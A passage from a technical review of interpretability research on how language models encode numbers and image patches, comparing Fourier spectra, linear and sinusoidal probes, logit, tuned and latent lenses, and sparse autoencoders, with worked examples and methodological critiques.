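The same four researchers, joined by Mikhail Belkin, later asked in *Convergent Evolution* whether a spike shows that a model has organised its numbers by digit. They trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network) and an LSTM (an older recurrent network) on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, with the Llama 3 tokenizer. The first two had roughly 300 million parameters each, and the LSTM had 232 million. For comparison, they also took the spectrum after replacing each number's embedding with the number of times it occurs in the training text.

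All four had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and so did every pre-trained model examined, from GloVe to DeepSeek V3. The counts presumably have these spikes because people write round numbers more often, so the counts jump at multiples of 5 and 10.

Fu and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to predict the remainder of each integer from 0 to 999 after division by $T$, which for $T = 10$ is its last digit. They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts what guessing would achieve:

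$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), the transformer scored 85 for the last digit (about 87% accuracy) and Gated DeltaNet scored 78. The LSTM and the raw counts were at chance, even though the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer. The difference in optimisers (the algorithms that adjust weights in training) doesn't explain the gap between the transformer and the LSTM, because a transformer trained with the LSTM's optimiser still scored 72.

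### Why power does not guarantee readability

A theorem in the same paper explains how this can happen. Group the numbers by their remainder $r$ and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding in each group and $\mu$ the average over all numbers. When $T$ divides $N$, the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics is

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \lVert F_{\ell/T} \rVert^2 = \frac{N}{T} \sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2$$

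The spectrum therefore measures how far apart the group averages are, but not how widely each group's members scatter around their average, and a classifier's accuracy depends on both.

According to the theorem, if $\Phi_T = 0$, no linear probe can identify the remainder better than chance. But there are also embeddings with arbitrarily large power on which no linear probe beats chance by more than an arbitrarily small margin.

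A small example illustrates the second part. For $n$ from 0 to 7, let $r$ be the remainder and $m$ the quotient when $n$ is divided by 2, and let $e(n) = r + Bm$ be the one-dimensional embedding of $n$.

| $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e(n)$ with $B = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $e(n)$ with $B = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A wave of period 2 alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, so a row's component at that period is its alternating sum divided by $\sqrt{8}$. Both rows have an alternating sum of $-4$, which gives a power of $16/8 = 2$. With $B = 0$, a threshold at 0.5 separates odd from even perfectly. With $B = 1$, the even numbers lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the odd numbers at 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the best threshold classifies five of the eight correctly (62.5%). Extending the second row to all numbers below 1,000 raises the power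 to 250 and lowers the best accuracy to 50.1%.

The first part is too strong if we take "no linear probe" literally. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings $-1, 1, -1, 1, 2, -2$. The odd and even averages are both zero, so there is no power at period 2, but a threshold at zero still classifies four of the six correctly as odd or even. The statement holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe Fu and colleagues used, when it is fitted to all the numbers. When the odd and even averages are equal, the best fit gives the embedding zero weight.

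Real embeddings have many coordinates, which can make the signal recoverable. If the example had a second coordinate equal to $m$, a linear probe could subtract $B$ times that coordinate from the first and recover $r$ exactly. The probe's success depends on whether the groups are far apart, compared with their scatter, along some direction. Fu and colleagues measured the largest ratio of separation to scatter for the last digit and found it about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. When they changed the LSTM so that each layer added to its input instead of replacing it, as transformer layers do, the score for the last digit rose from chance to 39, and the score for odd or even to 85.

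They also altered the training text to find out where readable digits come from. The transformer's spikes survived every change, but its scores for the last digit did not:

| Change to the training data | $\kappa$ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| No number visible to any other | 45 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 41 |
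| Numbers replaced by runs of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | chance |

In the last condition, the surrounding text contains no clue about which number will appear, so only the overall frequencies of the numbers are left, and these are enough to produce the spikes. A researcher who looked only at the spectrum could conclude that the model has learned to represent digits, when the spikes may only reflect how common round numbers are.

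Like the sinusoidal probe on OLMo 2 32B, a probe for remainders can fail on a model that handles numbers well. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums whose operands and answers were all single tokens. One transformer learned to solve unseen sums, but the probes for remainders stayed near chance. The task did not require the model to organise numbers by their last digit. In sums with longer numbers, which span several tokens, each output token is a remainder after division by 1,000, and the probes became nearly perfect.

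*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reports a similar failure with circular probes. Circular and linear probes mostly gave the same results about which digits of an answer a model had computed. In one group of models, however, the circular probes failed to recover the digits even though the models did the task well. The paper attributes this to these models not arranging digits in circles.

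### Linear, logarithmic or digit by digit

Researchers also disagree about how models arrange numbers overall. In the probing experiments above, Zhu and colleagues concluded that the encoding is linear, Levy and Geva found a circle for each digit, and Kadlčík and colleagues found waves of many periods. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, argue for a logarithmic scale, on which 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000.

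Part of the dispute arises because "linear" can describe either a type of probe or an evenly spaced scale. Zhu and colleagues used linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. If a weighted sum of an activation's entries gives the logarithm, then the numbers are spaced logarithmically along the direction defined by the weights. The result is therefore compatible with a logarithmic scale and is not evidence for even spacing.

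The rest of the dispute is about method, as AlQuabeh and colleagues show within a single study. They gave models numbers clustered around successive powers of ten and projected the activations onto a single line in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction along which the activations vary most, without using labels. Partial least squares (PLS) picks the direction along which the activations vary most closely with the numbers. They then estimated the factor $\beta$ by which the gap between clusters grows at each power of ten. A $\beta$ of 1 means the gaps are equal and the scale is logarithmic, while a $\beta$ of 10 means the scale is linear.

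PLS gave a higher $\beta$ than PCA in all six models. For Mistral 7B, $\beta$ was 14.9 with PLS and 1.05 with PCA, though the PLS estimate was very uncertain. For Llama 2 7B, it was 2.62 with PLS and 0.83 with PCA. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA because they say PLS distorts the spacing to match its labels. This objection is fair, since the largest numbers dominate the labels and PLS favours any direction that separates them from the rest. But PCA could also mislead, because its single direction captured only 31% to 60% of the variation in the activations, and the remainder could contain digit circles. The study also reports each method at the layer where it fitted best, so the two projections came from different layers.

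As in the probing experiments, length could also explain the result, because a line that tracked only the number of digits would look logarithmic. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with random strings of letters of matching lengths. The first direction usually captured much less of the variation for letters than for numbers, but in Pythia 2.8B the letters gave almost the same $\beta$ (0.53, against 0.54 for numbers) and nearly as consistent an order. In that model at least, the logarithmic spacing is weak evidence that the model represents magnitude.

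These layouts can coexist, because an activation has thousands of coordinates. Suppose a model stores the logarithm of a number along one direction with a wide spread, and its last digit on a small circle in two other directions. Distances between activations will depend almost entirely on the logarithm, but a circular probe can still read the digit if there is little noise in the circle's plane. Levy and Geva acknowledge that a model may have several redundant encodings.

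### An attempt to settle the dispute with distances

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tries to resolve the conflict with methods from psychophysics, the study of how perceived magnitudes relate to real ones. Weber's law states that the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed proportion of the magnitude. The main experiment used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and three kinds of magnitude: 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

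Each value appeared in five sentences, and Cacioli averaged its activations over them. The 26 numbers gave 325 pairwise distances at each layer. Cacioli compared these distances with the plain differences $|n_1 - n_2|$ and with the logarithmic differences $|\log n_1 - \log n_2|$. The logarithmic differences fitted better in both models, for all three kinds of magnitude and at every layer in the upper half of the network. Their rank correlation with the measured distances ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. For numbers in Llama's best layers, logarithmic differences explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances, while plain differences explained 14% to 32%. A third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same pattern for numbers, but the fit was looser.

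This is good evidence that rough size accounts for most of the distance between number activations in these models, but much weaker evidence against the other encodings. Cacioli preregistered a test for periodic structure, to be run only if the fits explained less than 20% of the variance at most layers for some model and kind of magnitude. The lowest value was 68%, so the test was not run. Only a model with almost no smooth scale would have met that condition, so a model with both a strong logarithmic scale and a complete set of digit circles would not have been tested for periodic structure.

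The choice of numbers also hides the most likely waves. Above 15, every value in the set ends in zero. A wave of period 2, 5 or 10 has the same height at all 16 values that end in zero, so a circle for the last digit adds nothing to the distance between any two of them. These values form 120 of the 325 pairs. The tens digit does vary, so the design could still detect some digit-wise codes. But the control for digits used how many digits a number has, while Levy and Geva's claim was about which digits it has. The number of digits explained 8% to 15% of the variance, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm. Cacioli also acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth, compressed scales.

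Cacioli trained a probe to find the direction of increasing magnitude, pushed activations along it, and measured how much the model's answers changed when it compared two quantities. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern is modest, the push changed the probability of an answer by 0.028 on average, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the pattern is strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the strongest pattern are not the ones the model uses to compare numbers.

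The contrast is suggestive but not conclusive. It is much smaller in Mistral, where the ratios are 2.9 for the earlier layer and 2.3 for the later one. The paper also gives the effect at Llama's layer 23 as both 0.001 and 0.011, and only the second figure matches the reported ratio. The probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so countless directions would have fitted perfectly, and later layers may not use the one it found. The model may also have moved the relevant information to other tokens by layer 23. This version of the experiment was exploratory. In the planned version, both models answered almost every question correctly before the intervention, which left little room for it to help or harm.

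The models' behaviour is a separate reason not to equate an orderly layout with an ability. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations or distances, even though the logarithmic pattern was present. The questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, so the models may have failed to convert units rather than to compare magnitudes. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it.

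*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up on the same numbers, measured how much the activation for a number varies from one sentence to another. In people and animals, the variability of perceived magnitude grows in proportion to the magnitude. In the models, the variability of activations fell slightly as numbers grew. It correlated strongly (about 0.84) with how often each number occurs in text, perhaps because common numbers appear in more varied contexts. So frequency, which produced the misleading Fourier spikes, is also closely tied to the variability that determines whether a probe can tell numbers apart.

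### Similar digits or similar values

Distances between numbers can also reflect how similar the numbers look when written. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025), six language models rated the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. The study compared these ratings with a logarithmic distance and with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Edit distance is one between 100 and 200 but three between 99 and 100.

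On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Edit distance therefore explained about 12 percentage points of the variance that logarithmic distance did not. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers reduced the share that edit distance alone explained to 16%.

Marjieh and colleagues found the same mixture inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained two linear probes on the activation at the end of the prompt, one to predict logarithmic distance and the other to predict edit distance. The first probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. Even a perfect probe for logarithmic distance would show some correlation with edit distance, because numbers that are close in value often share digits.

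The confusion can affect decisions. A model that compares numbers by their digits will choose a test tube with 685 parts per million over one with 791 when asked which is closer to a required concentration of 785, because 685 and 785 differ in only one digit. On three-digit problems built this way, Llama 3.1 8B made that mistake 37% of the time and GPT-4o 0.02% of the time. With five digits, the rates rose to 47% and 0.4%.

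Cacioli regards the controls for digit count, tokenisation and frequency as an answer to this problem, but none of them compares the activations with edit distance. Multiples of ten below 100, such as 20, 30 and 90, are all one edit apart from each other, so they differ in size but not in string similarity. A sharper test would include pairs such as 199 and 200, which are close in value but share no digits, and pairs such as 200 and 900, which are far apart in value but differ in only one digit.

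## Lens experiments on long numbers and image patches

Lenses have the same form for numbers, image patches and ordinary words, so experiments with them directly test how well a general-purpose tool can explain specialised data.

### What each lens matches

The logit lens treats an activation from layer $\ell$ as if it had come from the last layer:

$$p_\ell^{\text{logit}} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(h_\ell)\big)$$

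Here $N$ is the rescaling the model applies just before its output layer, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The logit lens requires no training, and its output at the last layer equals the model's own prediction.

The tuned lens replaces $N(h_\ell)$ with its corrected activation, $W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, and gives the probabilities $p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}$. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and fit $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average of

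$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}\big) = \sum_v p_{\text{final}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{final}}(v)}{p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's final prediction. The target is therefore the model's own guess about the next token. It is neither the token at the current position nor anything earlier in the text.

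This target affects what the lens can reveal about the past. If $z_v$ is the score that the lens gives token $v$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_v} = p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(v) - p_{\text{final}}(v)$$

so training lowers the score of any token that the lens rates as more likely than the model does. In "a budget of 123456 dollars", Llama 3 has one token for 123 and another for 456. At 456, the model might give "dollars" a high probability and 123 almost none. If the lens gives 123 a probability of 10%, training pushes it down, even if the activation contains a perfect record of the 123.

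The logit lens isn't trained to push scores down, but its scores have the same meaning. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that the lens's top-ranked tokens may never show information the model uses later.

A newer design looks further ahead than the next token. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses a J-lens, which estimates how a small change to an activation affects the final layer at every position in the text:

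$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \sum_{t'} h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the last layer and $t$ and $t'$ are positions. Because the sum includes later positions, a number that matters only several words later can still contribute. But the average in that study comes from 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and a correction averaged over ordinary prose may not suit numbers.

### Earlier pieces of a long number

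Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the activation at the last token of a long number also encodes the earlier tokens. They took BBC news articles published after the models' training cut-off or release and replaced the numbers in them with values between $10^3$ and $10^{18}$, which take two to six tokens. They then trained sinusoidal probes, which assume that models encode numbers as waves, to recover every token of the number from the activation at the last token alone.

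In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe recovered the second-to-last piece with 99% accuracy. If the pieces of a number are independent of one another, the last token's embedding contains nothing about the earlier pieces, so attention must have copied the information across. This information is useful to the model because the place value of each piece depends on the others.

The probe's accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. The model may not carry information about the earlier tokens forward, or it may store it in a form that the probe misses. It doesn't need to carry this information forward, since later layers can still attend to the original tokens.

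The tuned lens gave very different results on the same model. Štefánik and colleagues restricted it to 1,000 candidate tokens, to match the number of answers available to the probe, and checked how often the earlier token ranked first. For numbers, its accuracy was about 50% at best, and it recovered no tokens from more than two positions earlier. For ordinary words, it sometimes recovered tokens from five positions earlier. Someone who used only the tuned lens could conclude that the model retains earlier words but soon loses earlier digits. Štefánik and colleagues attribute the poor results on numbers to the lens, which they say is inefficient for numbers and underestimates what the activation contains.

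They are right that the lens underestimates the information present, since the probe scored 99% on numbers absent from training. But the experiment doesn't establish why the lens did worse, because the two tools differ in more than their assumptions about numbers. The probe was trained on the correct earlier pieces, while the lens was trained on the model's next-token predictions, never with an earlier piece as a label. Even a lens perfectly suited to numbers would do badly at this task if the model did not expect the earlier piece to come next.

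The better results for words may have the same cause. News articles repeat their key words, so a model often assigns some probability to a recent word appearing again, whereas the pieces of a random number are unlikely to recur. The experiment also had no supervised probe for earlier words, so it can't show how much the lens missed for them. It therefore shows that the tuned lens misses numbers, but not that it misses a larger share of the available information for numbers than for words.

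### The missing control

To separate the effect of the training target from the effect of assuming waves, researchers could train a classifier with no numerical assumption on the same activations and labels:

$$\text{score}_n(h) = w_n^T h + b_n$$

The classifier learns an independent row $w_n$ for each possible piece $n$, so it can't identify a value that didn't appear in training. The test should therefore hold out whole numbers rather than values of a piece. For example, if 123456 is in the training set and 123789 is in the test set, the classifier has been trained on the piece 123 but not on the number 123789.

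If the plain classifier also reached about 99%, the advantage over the lens would come from the labels, and assuming waves would mainly help the probe generalise from fewer examples. If it stayed near 50% even with plenty of data, the advantage would come from the assumption of waves. A variant of the experiment would keep the tuned lens's design, including the output layer, but train its correction to predict the earlier piece. This would show whether the output layer's rows for numbers are good enough to read the numbers.

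The closest evidence suggests that supervision explains a large part of the gap. *Convergent Evolution* applied ordinary linear classifiers to the last token of numbers up to 999,999, in the middle layer of several models. In the pre-trained models, the classifiers recovered the remainder after division by 100 almost perfectly, and they could still separate remainders after division by 1,000 and 10,000. For 123456, the remainder after division by 10,000 is 3456. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes, the 3 belongs to the earlier token, so a classifier that assumes nothing about waves must have recovered at least that digit. The result covers only one digit of the earlier token, and the experiment did not include a tuned lens.

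### Does the answer to a sum emerge gradually?

Differences between tools also affect accounts of how models do arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to argue that a model adding two numbers gradually refines its prediction across layers. Štefánik and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The result of $x_1 + x_2$ is" and trained probes at each layer to predict the correct result. For addition, these probes recovered the result more precisely in early layers than earlier work had found. Štefánik and colleagues say this conflicts with gradual refinement and fits a rival account, in which late layers combine the operands.

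Results in their own appendix complicate that conclusion. They measured how far the probed value was from the correct one at each layer of Llama 3.2 3B. For all four arithmetic operations, the average error tended to shrink from layer to layer, though it rose at a few layers. They describe this as the model "gradually refining across layers", which is close to the view they dispute.

The two accounts may describe different things, since a result could be decodable early and then gradually change into the format the output layer uses. A probe at each layer would find it early, while the logit lens would show it emerging later. The studies also used different models; Zhou and colleagues used a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on addition.

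The error curve also doesn't show whether the model refines each answer gradually, because it averages over many problems. If the model solved each problem in a single step, but at different layers for different problems, such as layer 10 for some and layer 20 for others, the average error could still fall smoothly. Tracking individual problems through the layers would distinguish gradual refinement from single-step solutions.

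There is also a reason for caution about early readings of a sum, because a linear probe can itself add two stored operands, $a$ and $b$. A classifier can do this too, by giving each candidate $n$ the score

$$n(a+b) - \tfrac{1}{2}n^2$$

which is highest at $n = a+b$. For each $n$, this is a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ plus a constant, so a linear reader can compute it. The probe would need very precise values of both operands to get the answer exactly right, so this probably doesn't explain all of the early accuracy, but it makes the layer where a probe first succeeds a poor estimate of the layer where the model does the sum.

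The way a model outputs its answer also affects what a lens can show. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, small models that output a three-digit result as one token had encoded all three digits by the equals sign. Models that output one digit at a time had encoded only the next digit, so a lens at that position could not show the rest of the answer.

### LatentLens: comparing image patches with words in context

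Image patches pose a different problem for lenses because they have no tokens in the vocabulary. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder usually turns a picture into a list of vectors, one for each patch. A small network called a connector then converts each vector into the format of a token embedding, and a language model processes the converted vectors alongside text. Researchers often apply the logit lens to the resulting activations. For example, *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) interprets the lens's probabilities for a patch as a description of the patch's contents.

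Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, argue that this approach makes image tokens look much less meaningful than they are. Their alternative, LatentLens, compares an image token with words as the language model represents them in the middle of a sentence. It has three steps:

1. Run about three million short image descriptions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model. Store the activations of their words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of each vocabulary token.
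2. Take the activation of an image token at any layer and compute its cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) with every stored activation, including those from other layers.
3. Return the five closest matches, with the phrases they came from.

The logit lens also compares an activation with stored vectors, but its stored vectors are the rows of the output layer, and it uses a dot product instead of cosine similarity. A third method, EmbeddingLens, compares the image token with the model's input embeddings. LatentLens differs from these two mainly in which vectors it compares the activation with.

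Krojer and colleagues tested all three methods on 15 vision-language models. Six were existing models, and they built the other nine by pairing three language models with three vision encoders and training only the connector on image captions. They tested 100 patches per model at each layer they examined. For each patch, GPT-5 received the image with the patch marked and judged whether any of the five words the method returned related to the patch. On average across all models and layers, it judged 68% of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens.

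The logit lens did worst in the early layers, where fewer than 25% of tokens were interpretable in each of the nine purpose-built models. In late layers of the models based on OLMo, that share reached 60% to 80%. With LatentLens, the share was much steadier, mostly between 60% and 85% at every layer.

This may be because image tokens most resemble word activations from the language model's middle layers, typically layers 8 to 16, even before the model has processed them. Image tokens also change little as they pass through the network, while word activations soon become very different from their initial embeddings. Comparing an image token with input embeddings or output rows therefore means comparing it with words in a different format from its own.

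### Why the tuned lens did not help

The tuned lens applies a correction that converts one layer's format to another's, so it should have fixed at least part of the problem if the format were the only problem. Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses for four of their models on about 1.15 million image tokens from 2,000 pictures. The table gives the percentage of image tokens judged interpretable, averaged over layers.

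| Method | OLMo 7B with CLIP | Qwen2 7B with SigLIP | Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | Llama 3 8B with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | 72.3 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 62.3 |
| Logit lens | 34.3 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Tuned lens | 25.2 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.9 |

The tuned lens did slightly better than the logit lens in one model and worse in the other three. These lenses were trained only on image tokens, so a mismatch between training on text and testing on images can't explain the result. *What do your logits know?* (2026) does have that mismatch, because it studies models answering questions about images but uses tuned lenses trained on a general collection of text.

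A more likely explanation is that the tuned lens learns to match the model's final prediction, which may not describe the image. In the nine purpose-built models, training rewarded the correct caption words and ignored whatever the model would output at the image tokens, so the final prediction at a patch of sky need not be "sky". Matching that prediction may even remove a description that was visible earlier. In the OLMo model, the tuned lens improved the score in the early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 percentage points in the last ones.

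The logit lens can also fail because another part of the activation obscures the description. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the lens to image patches in late layers and mostly got commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component that these activations shared with text in general, the lens returned words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck" for the same patches. These are selected examples, not a measured success rate, but they suggest that a simple correction can sometimes make a general-purpose lens work.

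Stronger evidence that the lens's scores contain useful information comes from Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*. Instead of reading the top few words, they used the logit lens to rank the correct attribute of an object, such as "yellow", against other candidates from the same category. If $T$ is the set of tokens for the correct word and $C$ the set of competitors, the score for image token $k$ at layer $\ell$ is the share of competitors that rank below it:

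$$s_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{u \in C} \mathbb{1}\Big[\operatorname{rank}_\ell(k,u) > \min_{v \in T}\operatorname{rank}_\ell(k,v)\Big]$$

They combined the scores of the patches showing the object into one score per layer. A small classifier used these scores to predict whether the object had the attribute.

The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In LLaVA 1.6 7B, the method scored 0.97 for colour, 0.97 for material and 0.91 for shape. Linear classifiers trained directly on the activations scored 0.93, 0.94 and 0.83. A method that used the highest probability the logit lens gave the correct word, without comparing it to competing words, scored 0.79, 0.83 and 0.64.

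So the output layer can reveal visual attributes even when they would not appear among a patch's top five words. The method needs labelled examples and a list of candidates, so it loses the logit lens's advantage of working without labels. But the specialised part is small and requires no assumptions about how the model arranges colours or shapes.

### The couch and the potato

The LatentLens study includes an image containing printed words. At the image token showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato". The language model had apparently treated the picture of the word much like the word itself and predicted a likely next word, as in "couch potato".

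Both results are correct. LatentLens found the stored words that most resembled the activation, and the logit lens found what the model would output next. A researcher who took "potato" as a description of the patch would wrongly conclude that the model had misidentified the image, when it had processed the image well enough to continue the phrase.

Logit lens results are harder to interpret for a photograph than for text. If the lens returns "potato" for "couch", we can recognise the next word of a familiar phrase, but a patch of brick wall has no obvious next word. An odd result there could be a continuation, a leftover from the model's training on text or a sign that the model has not recognised the wall.

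### How much does 68% mean?

The score depends on what GPT-5 accepts as a match. Krojer and colleagues compared its judgments with their own on 1,020 cases across the three methods. The two sets of judgments agreed 84.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, which indicates substantial agreement beyond chance. This supports the ranking of the methods, although the researchers were checking their own study. They and GPT-5 also applied the same lenient standard, counting a token as interpretable if just one of its five words described something visible in the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture.

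The study's other experiments show how much vague words can add to the interpretability score. After one model's connector had been trained on only 800 examples, GPT-5 already judged about 12% of tokens interpretable. When the researchers trained a connector only to identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, the score fell by 34 percentage points to about 38%, and the words that still counted were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A score of 68% is well above this level, but it doesn't mean that LatentLens gives a specific description of two-thirds of patches.

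The stored phrases also favour LatentLens because they all describe images, so nearly every answer is a word that could apply to a picture. The logit lens chooses from the whole vocabulary, including fragments of words, computer code and other languages. Restricting it to words from the same image descriptions would separate the benefit of a better vocabulary from the benefit of words in context. The size of the collection matters less. In three of the models, a random 1% of the stored activations gave an average of 67%, compared with 72% for the full collection.

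Results for the existing models were more mixed than the average suggests. LatentLens scored 86% on Molmo 7B, 78% on Molmo 72B, and between 55% and 62% on Qwen2-VL 7B and LLaVA 1.5 7B. On Qwen2.5-VL 32B and LLaVA-NeXT 34B it scored 33% to 35%, which still beat the other two methods. The paper's summary says most image tokens are interpretable in every model, but in these two most were not. Size alone doesn't explain the drop, since Molmo 72B, the largest model, did well.

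Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words that LatentLens returns are related to the model's behaviour. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable image tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but considered the results too preliminary to report. One reason to doubt a close link is that models with the DINOv2 encoder wrote much worse captions than the others (4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1), yet their image tokens were about as interpretable.

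LatentLens makes no assumption about the structure of images and could in principle work on speech or any other input that a language model processes. Its success is a good reason to check the logit lens before applying it to images, but a weaker reason to replace general-purpose tools with specialised ones.

### A count that the output layer does not read

Sometimes a probe and a lens give different results because the model fails to output what it has represented. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked language models how many times an animal such as a cat appeared in a short passage. In Qwen3 8B, a linear probe predicted the count from the average activation at the animal's mentions, explaining up to 99.7% of the variance. The logit lens, applied to the same averages, picked the correct number from 1 to 20 at most 23.4% of the time. The probe's direction was nearly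 perpendicular to the output layer's rows for numbers, about as far from them as a random direction would be.

The logit lens gave a fair picture of what the model could output, so this was not a failure of the lens. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the lens was correct 41.6% of the time at its best layer, and the model's final output was correct 38.6% of the time. The lens would be misleading only if taken as a measure of whether the count was present.

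Garcia also tried a version of the tuned lens, a learned map from each layer to the final activations, and it performed at chance in every layer. This result is less informative than it seems, because chance performance in the last few layers suggests that the map was poorly fitted. A well-fitted map should do about as well in those layers as the model's own output.

The probe's success needs care as well, because averaging can do some of the counting. Suppose the activation at each mention records only how many mentions have occurred so far. With $n$ mentions, the average is

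$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

and a linear probe can easily recover $n$, even though the model may not have represented the total at any single mention.

This could matter most at layer 0, where the probe explained 97.7% of the variance. If that layer contains the raw embeddings, every "cats" has the same vector, and averaging them gives the same result however many there are. The probe must then be detecting something else that varies with the count, such as the singular "cat" when there is only one. If layer 0 includes the first round of attention, its vectors could contain a running tally or a rough signal of repetition. The probe is also less precise than its score suggests. The counts were 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 in equal numbers, so its typical error is about 0.6, enough to confuse neighbouring counts.

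Garcia's results at the last token avoid the problem of averaging because they come from a single position that the model uses. A regression there explained at least 99% of the variance from layer 2 onwards, and in a test with counts from 1 to 9, rounding its output at layer 2 gave the right count 96% of the time. A logistic classifier trained on activations from layer 2 was right only 47.8% of the time, although it reached 100% on the final layer. With the ten digits on a circle, the opposite happened: the classifier succeeded and the regression failed. If the early layers store the count along a line, a regression only has to find one direction, while a classifier has to learn a separate boundary between each pair of neighbouring counts.

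## Sparse autoencoders on cyclic and continuous quantities

Among general-purpose tools, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most likely to find unsuspected structure, because they need neither labels nor a stored list of words. But they depend on an assumption about how models store concepts that does not hold for circles and curves.

### One direction per concept

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation $h$ into latent strengths $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

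$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each latent's strength $z_j$ is either zero or positive. Training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength, $\lambda \sum_j z_j$, while keeping each column $d_j$ of $D$ at length 1. Without this constraint, training could lower the penalty simply by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller. TopK, a newer design, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each activation.

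Latent $j$ can add only $z_j d_j$ to the reconstruction, so the objective models a concept as one direction that is present to some degree. This suits a concept like "Arabic text", which a passage can contain more or less of. It suits days of the week less well, because Tuesday and Wednesday are different positions in a cycle, not different amounts of the same thing.

### Covering a circle with latents

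Suppose a model stores a quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has $N$ latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. Four latents, in two opposite pairs, are enough to rebuild every point exactly. Further latents cannot improve on that, but they do reduce the penalty. A point halfway between two latents needs both of them, at a total strength of $1/\cos(\pi/N)$, while a point that lies on a latent's direction needs a strength of only 1. Averaged over the circle, exact reconstruction costs

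$$\frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N}$$

A tight limit on the number of active latents also favours a larger dictionary. If only one latent can be active at a time, the worst reconstruction error is $\sin(\pi/N)$, which shrinks as the number of latents $N$ grows.

| Latents on the circle | 4 | 8 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total strength for exact reconstruction | 1.27 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Worst error with one active latent | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

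Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general version of both results in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Under the penalty on total strength, adding a direction lowers the best achievable loss even when the existing directions reconstruct the feature perfectly. They caution that this does not show that TopK training must produce a fragmented dictionary.

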